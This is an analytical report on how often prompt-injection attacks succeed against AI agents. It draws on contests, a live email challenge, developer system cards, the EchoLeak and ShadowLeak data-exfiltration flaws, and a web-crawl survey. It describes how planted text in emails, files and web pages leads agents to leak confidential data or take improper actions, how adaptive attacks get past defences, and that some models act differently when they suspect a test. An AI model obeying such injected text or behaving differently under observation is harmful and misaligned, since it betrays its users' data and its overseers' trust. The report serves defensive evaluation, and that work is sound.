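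The contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated office and travel tasks. Contestants wrote text that the agent would find in a tool result, saw how the agent responded and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. First place paid $8,000, and the author of the shortest working attack on each challenge held a $200 prize until somebody found a shorter one. The $200 prize encouraged people to keep working on challenges they had already beaten, and each further try changed the success rate.

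Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with an automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 tries per combination. The contestants together succeeded on all 29, but each combination required only one success from as many as several hundred people. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

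The search also had much higher success rates than a static test, which used a single attack template that comes with AgentDojo. The search generated new attacks, observed the responses and improved the most promising attacks. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each method succeeded and the median number of tries the search needed when it succeeded. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model separate trusted from untrusted text. PIGuard is a classifier that scans for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

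| Defence | Model | Static test | Search | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

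The GPT-5 Mini results show how misleading a static test can be. The template never worked on this model, even without a defence, so any defence tested with it would have scored perfectly. The search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Some of the gap arises because the search had 800 tries per scenario, more than the template had. But the search usually needed far fewer than 800, and an attacker who can send dozens of emails could make that many tries.

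Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it from 100% to 71% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The contest's success rates per submission are much less useful for comparing defences. Each defended challenge had an undefended version with the same task. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The defence probably did not make the model so much weaker. Contestants may have developed an attack on the undefended version and reused it, or stronger contestants may have spent more time on the defended one. With MELON, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, but the same problems affect that comparison. A fair test would assign contestants at random to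 one version and give them equal numbers of tries.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection cannot add a new action to such a plan and attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. The team also notes that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore an injection, but they provide little evidence about defences that limit what the agent can do.

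### Six thousand failed attacks on a live assistant

In February 2026, the developer Irarrázaval invited the public to attack a working AI assistant by email, as he describes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026). He set up the assistant, Fiu, with OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. Fiu ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets. Its 15-line prompt prohibited it from revealing the file or following certain kinds of instruction in emails. Anyone who got the secrets out would win a prize, which sponsors raised to $1,000 on 26 February (hackmyclaw, 2026).

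About 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in the first three days. The totals later reached 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). No one obtained the secrets.

The rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 3/6,000, or 0.05%, if the 6,000 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. That is a tenth of the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena. But the attempts were neither independent nor equally good, and counting them in other ways gives a much higher limit.

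| What counts as one trial | Number without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| An email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| A sender | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| An email sent before Fiu noted a security exercise | about 500 | 0.6% |
| An email from a skilled attacker, if 1% were | 60 | about 5% |
| An assistant with its own setup and secrets | 1 | 95% |

Counting senders makes sense because one person's emails were often similar. One sender tried 20 variations in four minutes. If the first failed because of a flaw they all shared, the other 19 added little information.

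The third row accounts for the assistant's memory. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its notes that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked like further attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. A normal assistant might receive one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones, with no such warning. The later emails therefore tested an unusually suspicious assistant, and some may not have tested it because it skipped them.

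The fourth row uses an invented share of skilled attackers, since nobody measured it. Irarrázaval says that most attacks were one-off attempts and that the obvious ones failed immediately. Thousands of failed weak emails don't lower the limit for a skilled attacker who tries something different. Most senders also learned almost nothing from a failure, because Fiu checked its mail only every few hours and had instructions not to reply without a person's approval, whereas contestants on Gray Swan's site saw the agent's response to each attempt.

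The last row matters most for applying the result to other assistants, because all 6,000 emails attacked one setup with one goal. In the Arena, contestants failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, even though they could see the full conversation. At that rate, a test of a single scenario would find no successful attack about two times in three, even though people can break the model in many others. The live challenge is still encouraging, because it used a newer model and drew far more attempts than those scenarios did on average. It shows that a short prompt and a strong model can withstand thousands of mostly simple attacks.

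Similarly, Willison thinks developers' efforts to train models against injection are working, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If he could afford it, Irarrázaval would change the test so that the agent answers every email, because he considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

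## Success rates in AI developers' own reports

An AI developer's own tests can include the safeguards that customers have, unlike Gray Swan's contests, and they record failed attempts, unlike bounty programs. System cards, which report these tests, therefore come closest to giving a success rate for a deployed system. However, the company that designs the tests also decides which results to publish.

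### How Anthropic produced one browser figure

A single rate reflects many choices, as the test behind the zero for Claude Opus 5 shows. For the surface, or kind of environment, Anthropic chose a web browser operated through Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It selected 129 scenarios that it had not used in training. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts per scenario, and a program in each scenario checked whether the injection had succeeded. Anthropic ran the test once without safeguards and once with "auto mode", its strongest protection. In auto mode, probes check each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

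Some of these choices raise the rate. Anthropic kept only scenarios in which the agent is certain to see the planted text, so its rate is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent has read it. If an agent read the text on only half its visits to a page, the rate per visit would be half as high. Anthropic also notes that its attackers get many tries at a known target, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt.

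The choice of safeguards is harder to interpret, because some customers have neither of the tested configurations. Cowork always runs the probes, but Anthropic published no browser rate for the probes alone. For customers with auto mode off, the rate should lie between zero and 3.70%, the result without safeguards. With extended reasoning on, the probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 by 68% in the coding test and 54% in the computer-use test. Similar cuts would give about 1.2% to 1.7% in the browser. This is only a guess, since the probes made no measurable difference to computer use when extended reasoning was off.

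Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's programming interface may have less protection than users of its browser products. The technology news site VentureBeat noted that the interface supplies an earlier model, Opus 4.8, without the safeguards in those products. The attack success rate without safeguards is a better starting point for these companies, although their own instructions, tools and permissions will change it.

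### Anthropic's results from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's browser test of November 2025 covered Opus 4.5 and three other models. Improved safeguards cut the success rate of prompt injection against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The rates for the other three models fell from between 12.0% and 13.8% without safeguards to between 1.9% and 2.4% with the improved ones, so the safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. The original safeguards were much less effective. They cut the rates for two models by about a fifth, but the reduction for Opus 4.5 was small enough to be due to chance.

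Half a year later, the browser rate without safeguards seemed to have quadrupled, to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had changed the test, so the newer model was probably not weaker. The 2025 test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques, while the 2026 test used attacks by professional red-teamers. According to VentureBeat, the rate also rose from 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 in the older test to 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in the newer one. Such large increases in two model lines suggest that the attacks improved.

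Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%). With safeguards, VentureBeat reported a rate of 0.5% from the model's May 2026 card, but Anthropic's July card gives 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Both documents give the same 31.5% without safeguards, so the safeguards probably changed in between.

The success rate against Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, varied even more with the model's environment and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, no attack succeeded in a coding environment within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

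If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. By the 200th it would have been practically 100%, because the chance of 200 failures in a row is about 1 in 10^17. The scenarios must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty. The published percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14, the attacker failed all 200 attempts in three scenarios and had an average success rate of nearly 23% in the other 11.

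A result from 14 scenarios is also imprecise. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 78.6% would run from about 49% to 95%.

The Opus 5 card gives results for four models in coding, computer use and the browser. The table shows the results with extended reasoning on. The safeguards are the probes alone for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

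| Surface and model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards | Scenarios, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
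| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

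A low success rate on one surface does not reliably predict the rate on another. Without safeguards, fewer than 1% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in coding and computer use, but almost 30% succeeded in the browser. The tests used different attackers, attempts and scenarios, so the gap may come from the tests as much as from the model.

The probes protected better against single attempts than against persistent attackers. In computer use, they lowered the share of attempts that succeeded for all four models in the table, but the number of scenarios with at least one success never fell by more than one, and for Opus 4.8 it rose from 7 to 8. With 200 attempts per scenario, an attacker will usually still succeed at least once even if the probes prevent a third or half of the successes.

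Counting by scenario also narrows the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser tests. Without safeguards, each attempt was four times as likely to succeed against Opus 5, but attackers succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 9 against Sonnet 5. About 48 attempts succeeded in the 11 Opus 5 scenarios, or more than four in ten on average. About 12 succeeded in the 9 Sonnet 5 scenarios, mostly one in each. With 100 attempts per scenario instead of ten, attackers would probably have succeeded in many more scenarios against Sonnet 5, and relatively few more against Opus 5.

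In computer use without safeguards, the number of broken scenarios fell from probably 11 of 14 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5. This would be very fast progress for half a year if Anthropic kept the scenarios and the attacker the same, but it is unclear whether it did. In coding, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from zero against Opus 4.6 to 7.03% against Opus 4.8, then fell to 0.56% against Opus 5.

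Part of the latest fall in the coding rate may come from how the attacker prepared. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, practised against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios before Anthropic used it to test the new models. Attacks that suit an older model may fail on a newer one because the two behave differently, even if the newer model has weaknesses of its own. An attacker that practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often.

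Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic says the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. On misuse, it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instructions.

### Two versions of Gray Swan's benchmark

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark, which replays attacks from its contests. The version in the Opus 5 card has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the testers chose attacks that had worked on several models. For the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, averaged over the scenarios, Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The rates for OpenAI's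 GPT-5.6 were 20.0% for Sol, the largest of its three sizes, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

Very few successful attacks separate the best models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against Sol. If each attack ran once and every scenario had about the same number of attacks, these rates correspond to roughly 2, 6 and 35 successes out of 1,130. One more successful attack could change the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but would not bring either up to Sol's rate.

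OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, about four times the rate for Opus 5. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later contest. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 27.0% on this set and 20.0% on the smaller set used for Opus 5. If the larger set is harder for every model by the same factor, Astra's rate on the smaller one would be about 6.3%, still three times the rate for Opus 5. However, that is a strong assumption to make about two models from different companies.

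Safeguards make the comparison less favourable to Astra, because Opus 5 had none in the test, while OpenAI's 8.5% figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic accessed the other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include filters.

### OpenAI's figures for one model

One published rate of successful prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol is almost zero, and several others are far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in June the model scored 1.000, where 1 is best, against known attacks on connectors, which link it to services such as email. It scored 0.910 against stronger versions of the attacks for search and function-calling. In August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the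 new rates and notes that they do not measure the probability of a breach in actual use.

The table converts the scores to attack success rates, on the assumption that a score is the share of attacks that failed.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Known attacks on connectors | 0% |
| GPT-Red, direct injection | 0.05% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, one attempt | 3.1% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection | 3.77% |
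| Known attacks on search and function-calling | 9.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Planted instructions on a message board | 52% |

The last row comes from the part of the Astra card about communication between agents. OpenAI gave the models a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI does not present this as a prompt-injection test, but the board contained text that could lead an agent to act against its user's wishes. The company revised the test repeatedly to provoke failures, so the 52% is weak evidence of how Sol behaves in ordinary browsing. Someone who reads only the card's injection section will miss the worst result for Sol.

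Within a single test, one type of attack can also succeed far more often than the average. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct injection that imitates the model's own reasoning and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts the rate for Sol at "below 10%", which is a large improvement but could still be up to 200 times the 0.05% average for GPT-Red's direct injections.

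Astra did better than Sol in every one of these comparisons. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, a reduction of about 18 times, and the rate for direct attacks on Astra was 0.01%. On Gray Swan's larger set, the rate fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of the difference between these reductions is mathematical, because a scenario where attacks almost always succeed can become much safer per attempt and still fail within 15 attempts. Astra may also have improved more against GPT-Red because OpenAI had trained it against that attacker.

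GPT-Red also attacked a live product, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts, so there is no success rate, but attacks practised in a simulation also worked on a deployed system.

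### What Google, Meta and Microsoft disclose

Google has published much less. VentureBeat compared the four companies' documents in spring 2026 and found no injection success rate for Gemini 3. Google said the model was more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors but gave no number. Its separate safety framework report covers red-teaming but not prompt injection. Customers have to rely on outsiders' figures, such as Gray Swan's for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

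Meta tested its defences on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no defence and 1.75% of the time with two of Meta's tools combined, a classifier and a program that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. A company that uses both tools with a different model could get different results. AgentDojo is also an easy test, since the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues often got past defences that had stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks.

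PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several layers of defence that Microsoft uses, but gives no attack success rates. The layers include hardened system prompts, a scanning service called Prompt Shields, and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on its own, so the high attack success rates they found may not apply to a Microsoft product that combines it with other layers.

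| Company and model | Published injection tests | Rates for repeated attempts | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Coding, computer use, browser, Gray Swan | Yes | Yes, but not for the probes alone in a browser |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red direct and indirect, Gray Swan | Yes, on Gray Swan | Gray Swan rate given with safeguards on |
| Google, Gemini 3 (spring 2026) | None | No | No |
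| Meta, Llama defences (spring 2026) | AgentDojo | No | Yes |

The company that discloses the most can look less secure than its competitors, and a buyer who ranked vendors by their worst published injection rate would favour those that published none. VentureBeat observed that the highest rates published that spring were Anthropic's, because its competitors had published nothing comparable to its 31.5% figure.

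### Biases in self-testing and the replies

A developer can mislead readers with accurate results by publishing only its best test. Suppose a company runs five browser tests, each with 129 randomly chosen scenarios, on a product that attackers can break in 1% of such scenarios. Each test has a 27% chance of finding no successful attacks, so there is an 80% chance that at least one of the five will find none. If the company publishes only that test, readers will see a 0% success rate and underestimate the risk.

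This kind of selection seems less likely in Anthropic's tables, because they include results that the company had reason to hide. In the browser without safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5. Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 29.7% there, compared with 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview in a test with the same number of scenarios, according to VentureBeat. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 against attacks in coding. Anthropic may still have run tests that it did not publish.

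Both companies have also dropped tests. Anthropic no longer reports Gray Swan's older benchmark because its models were close to the maximum score, and OpenAI retired its two tests with known attacks for the same reason. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic had earlier dropped its measure of direct injection on the grounds that indirect attacks matter more to businesses. Replacing tests that are too easy makes sense, but it leaves readers without a continuous series of results, and the developer decides when a test has become too easy. Sol had failed against 9% of the search and function-calling attacks less than three months before OpenAI retired that test.

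Published scores can also change. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave it 0.963 on connectors, as VentureBeat reports, worse than the 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Two months later, the GPT-5.6 preview card gave GPT-5.5 a perfect 1.000. OpenAI explains that it tests recent versions of older models, so the scores may differ from those at launch. GPT-5.5 may well have improved after release, but anyone who reads only the later card will not see that it did worse than GPT-5.4 at launch.

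Training is a more serious problem for these tests. Anthropic rewards its models during training for resisting injections in simulated web pages, and OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks. Both practices are sensible ways to make a product safer, but if the test attacks resemble the training attacks, a model can score well without becoming equally resistant to other attacks.

Results for the three sizes of GPT-5.6 suggest that this may have happened. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna, the smallest, seems the most robust. Gray Swan's attacks produced the reverse order, with a success rate within 15 attempts more than twice as high against Luna as against Sol. One explanation is that all three models learned to resist GPT-Red, but the smaller ones generalised less well to other attackers. The scenarios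 also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to trust an outside attacker's ranking more than OpenAI's own.

Developers reply that they test on scenarios the model has never seen. Anthropic kept its 129 browser scenarios out of training, and OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success in new environments. Such tests show that a model has not simply memorised its answers, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, because a familiar trick can appear on an unfamiliar page. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. A similar split for prompt injection would answer the objection better than new scenarios alone.

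Another reply is that the attackers adapt. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The results of an adaptive test depend on the attacker's skill, and Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who attacks best. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. Eight months later OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red may have made more attempts, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any low success rate from tests that used only human attackers.

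Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and Fable 5.2, the version with stricter safeguards, voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a strange email is a test might ignore an instruction it would otherwise follow. The concern is smaller for Opus 5, which voiced suspicion less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

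Government testers provide some outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped build Gray Swan's benchmark, and the UK institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. But helping design a benchmark is different from attacking the finished product and publishing the success rate. An independent test of a product with its safeguards on, by attackers the developer did not choose, would resolve most of these objections.

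### Whether Opus 5 has solved browser injection

The evidence for Opus 5 is strongest when combined with the results for the other models. Anthropic tested auto mode in seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, with 1,290 attack attempts each. About 1,150 of the 9,030 attempts succeeded without safeguards, compared with two when auto mode was on. If the attacks were equally strong in both runs, auto mode let through about one in every 570 that would otherwise have succeeded.

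Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Gray Swan results support this, but the lack of successful browser attacks is due more to auto mode than to the model. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, only about 48 attacks worked on Opus 5. If auto mode lets through one working attack in 570, it would have about a 92% chance of stopping all 48. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no successful attacks with auto mode on, although Mythos 5 was eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5 without it.

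Anthropic says the two parts of auto mode fail independently because the probes check incoming text and the classifier checks outgoing actions. If 2% of otherwise successful attacks got past the probes and 5% got past the classifier, only 0.1% would get past both if the failures were independent. But an instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the user's task might fool both. In the worst case, every attack that got past the probes would also get past the classifier, so 2% would get past both. Anthropic has not published separate browser results for the two parts, so readers cannot check how often they fail together.

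Anthropic describes the browser test as adaptive, but it does not say whether the red-teamers could study auto mode's responses and revise their attacks. If they could not, the zero result has the same weakness as the near-zero results that Nasr and colleagues overturned. Even if they could, they had only ten attempts per scenario, fewer than Nasr and colleagues' automated search typically needed.

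Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the upper limit of 2.3% on the share of breakable ones would still allow many failures, because a popular product is used in far more than 129 situations. Outside attackers also had not yet tested Opus 5. Anthropic had reported a live bug bounty against each new model in earlier cards, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the results.

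Attackers can also exploit parts of a product that a browser test does not cover. VentureBeat reports that days after Anthropic launched Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make Cowork send a user's confidential documents to an attacker. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. It sent the data through Anthropic's web address, which Cowork's restrictions allowed. A more resistant model might have ignored the file, but any attack that did fool the model could still have sent data out the same way.

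In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) says that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved. One of Schneier's readers objected that the research he relied on concerns jailbreaks, and that a future system might be designed to separate trusted from untrusted text.

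Schneier's distinction fits the data, whoever is right about future systems. The results are good evidence that auto mode stops the kinds of attack Anthropic's red-teamers tried in a browser. They are weaker evidence about other surfaces, because the computer-use attacker still succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 with the probes on, and Anthropic gives no auto-mode result for computer use.

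## Attacks recorded outside tests

Accounts of prompt injection often confuse a researcher's demonstration that a product can leak data with an attack, in which someone uses such a flaw against a victim. This is especially true of accounts of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security discovered in January 2025.

### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that Aim demonstrated. The attacker sends an email to someone whose company uses Copilot. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything. When they later ask Copilot a question about their work, it may retrieve the email while looking for an answer. Text planted in the email then makes Copilot gather confidential information from the company's files and messages and send it to the attacker's server.

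Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June 2025, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

That statement has some credibility because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records. But the flaw remained unfixed for about four months after Aim found it, and victims may be unlikely to notice this kind of theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email could make the agent send out data from the user's inbox. Because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, the theft might not have appeared in the logs of the victim's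 browser or employer. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that it had victims either.

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Neither score measures how often attackers used the flaw or how many people it harmed.

Some later accounts described the demonstration as an actual theft. OrcaRouter (2026), a company that routes requests to AI models, wrote in a press release that "attackers exfiltrated corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot" in June 2025. By then Microsoft had fixed the flaw. A tally of attacks based on such accounts would include one for which there is no evidence.

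### How often attackers use known flaws

Data on ordinary software give some idea of how often attackers use the flaws that researchers find. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analyses data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 software flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. These were not prompt-injection flaws. The ratio for software flaws in general was similar, at 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

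The share of flaws that attackers use also depends on which flaws are counted. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI. Of these, 126 had become published entries in the catalogue, and attackers had used one, which is 0.8% of the published flaws but 0.004% of the findings.

All these shares may rise, because evidence of attacks often arrives late. Among the flaws that VulnCheck first listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and listing was 80 days. Official records can also be missing attacks that others have seen. Attackers used 61 of these flaws against vulnerable machines that VulnCheck runs as decoys, but the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had only 12 of the 61 on its list of exploited flaws.

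The 1.3% figure can't be applied directly to prompt injection. Attackers can keep using an ordinary flaw until each customer installs the update, but Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all customers before it became public. That should make such flaws less useful to criminals. However, an attacker may be able to reword an injection to get around a fix, so publication could still help criminals find a similar attack.

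### OWASP's ranking and its incident data

Prompt injection tops the August list from OWASP (2026) for the third year in a row because of a vote by practitioners. Incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. According to the software company Respan, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. It gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking and the vote three quarters. The security company ReversingLabs reports that this is enough for the data to move a risk by a tier when it differs greatly from the vote, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

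Also, not all of OWASP's incidents are attacks. Respan says they came from a database of harm caused by AI and from public vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak could therefore count as an incident even if it had no victims. Including researchers' discoveries should have raised the count for prompt injection, but prompt injection still fell outside the top ten. Classification may have lowered the count, since an injection that leaks data could be classified as sensitive information disclosure, the second risk on the list.

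### A formula for recorded incidents

OWASP's explanation for the low count, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, is strong defence. The rival explanations are that attackers rarely try and that their successes go unnoticed. Each of the three corresponds to a different term in one formula:

recorded incidents = items read × share carrying an attack × success rate × share detected and reported

Suppose AI assistants read a billion items, such as emails and web pages, and one in a million carries an attack. If 1% of those 1,000 attacks succeed, there are 10 successful attacks. If victims detect and report 10% of those, the public record contains one incident.

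Very different success rates can produce the same record of attacks. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row assumes a billion items.

| Situation | Hostile items | Success rate | Successful attacks | Detected and reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Attackers rarely try | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
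| Successes go unnoticed | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0.2% | 1 |

The highest success rate in the table is 5,000 times the lowest, so one recorded incident is almost useless for estimating the success rate unless the other terms are known. Having no recorded incidents would not help much either, because even if one is expected and incidents are independent, there is a 37% chance of recording none.

A company that runs an AI assistant could find out which explanation fits its own product. It could start by counting hostile items in a random sample of everything sent to the assistant, including items its filters block. Few hostile items would suggest that attackers rarely try. If there were many, the company could replay them in a copy of the product, with the usual safeguards on, to measure how often they succeed. To estimate what share of successful attacks it detects, it could plant harmless test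 injections that are known to work and count how many its security team reports. A low share would mean that real attacks could also be succeeding unnoticed.

The explanations can overlap, because good defences may persuade criminals that prompt injection isn't worth the trouble. Researchers counting hostile items would then find few attempts. They could test for this effect by checking whether attempts increase after someone publishes a way around the defences.

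### Hostile text on the open web

The share of items carrying an attack is easiest to measure on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, and found that more than half were something else, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

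Site operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites, and less than 2% were in visitors' comments. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from two other sources and then classified the injections by purpose, allowing more than one purpose for each.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
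| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
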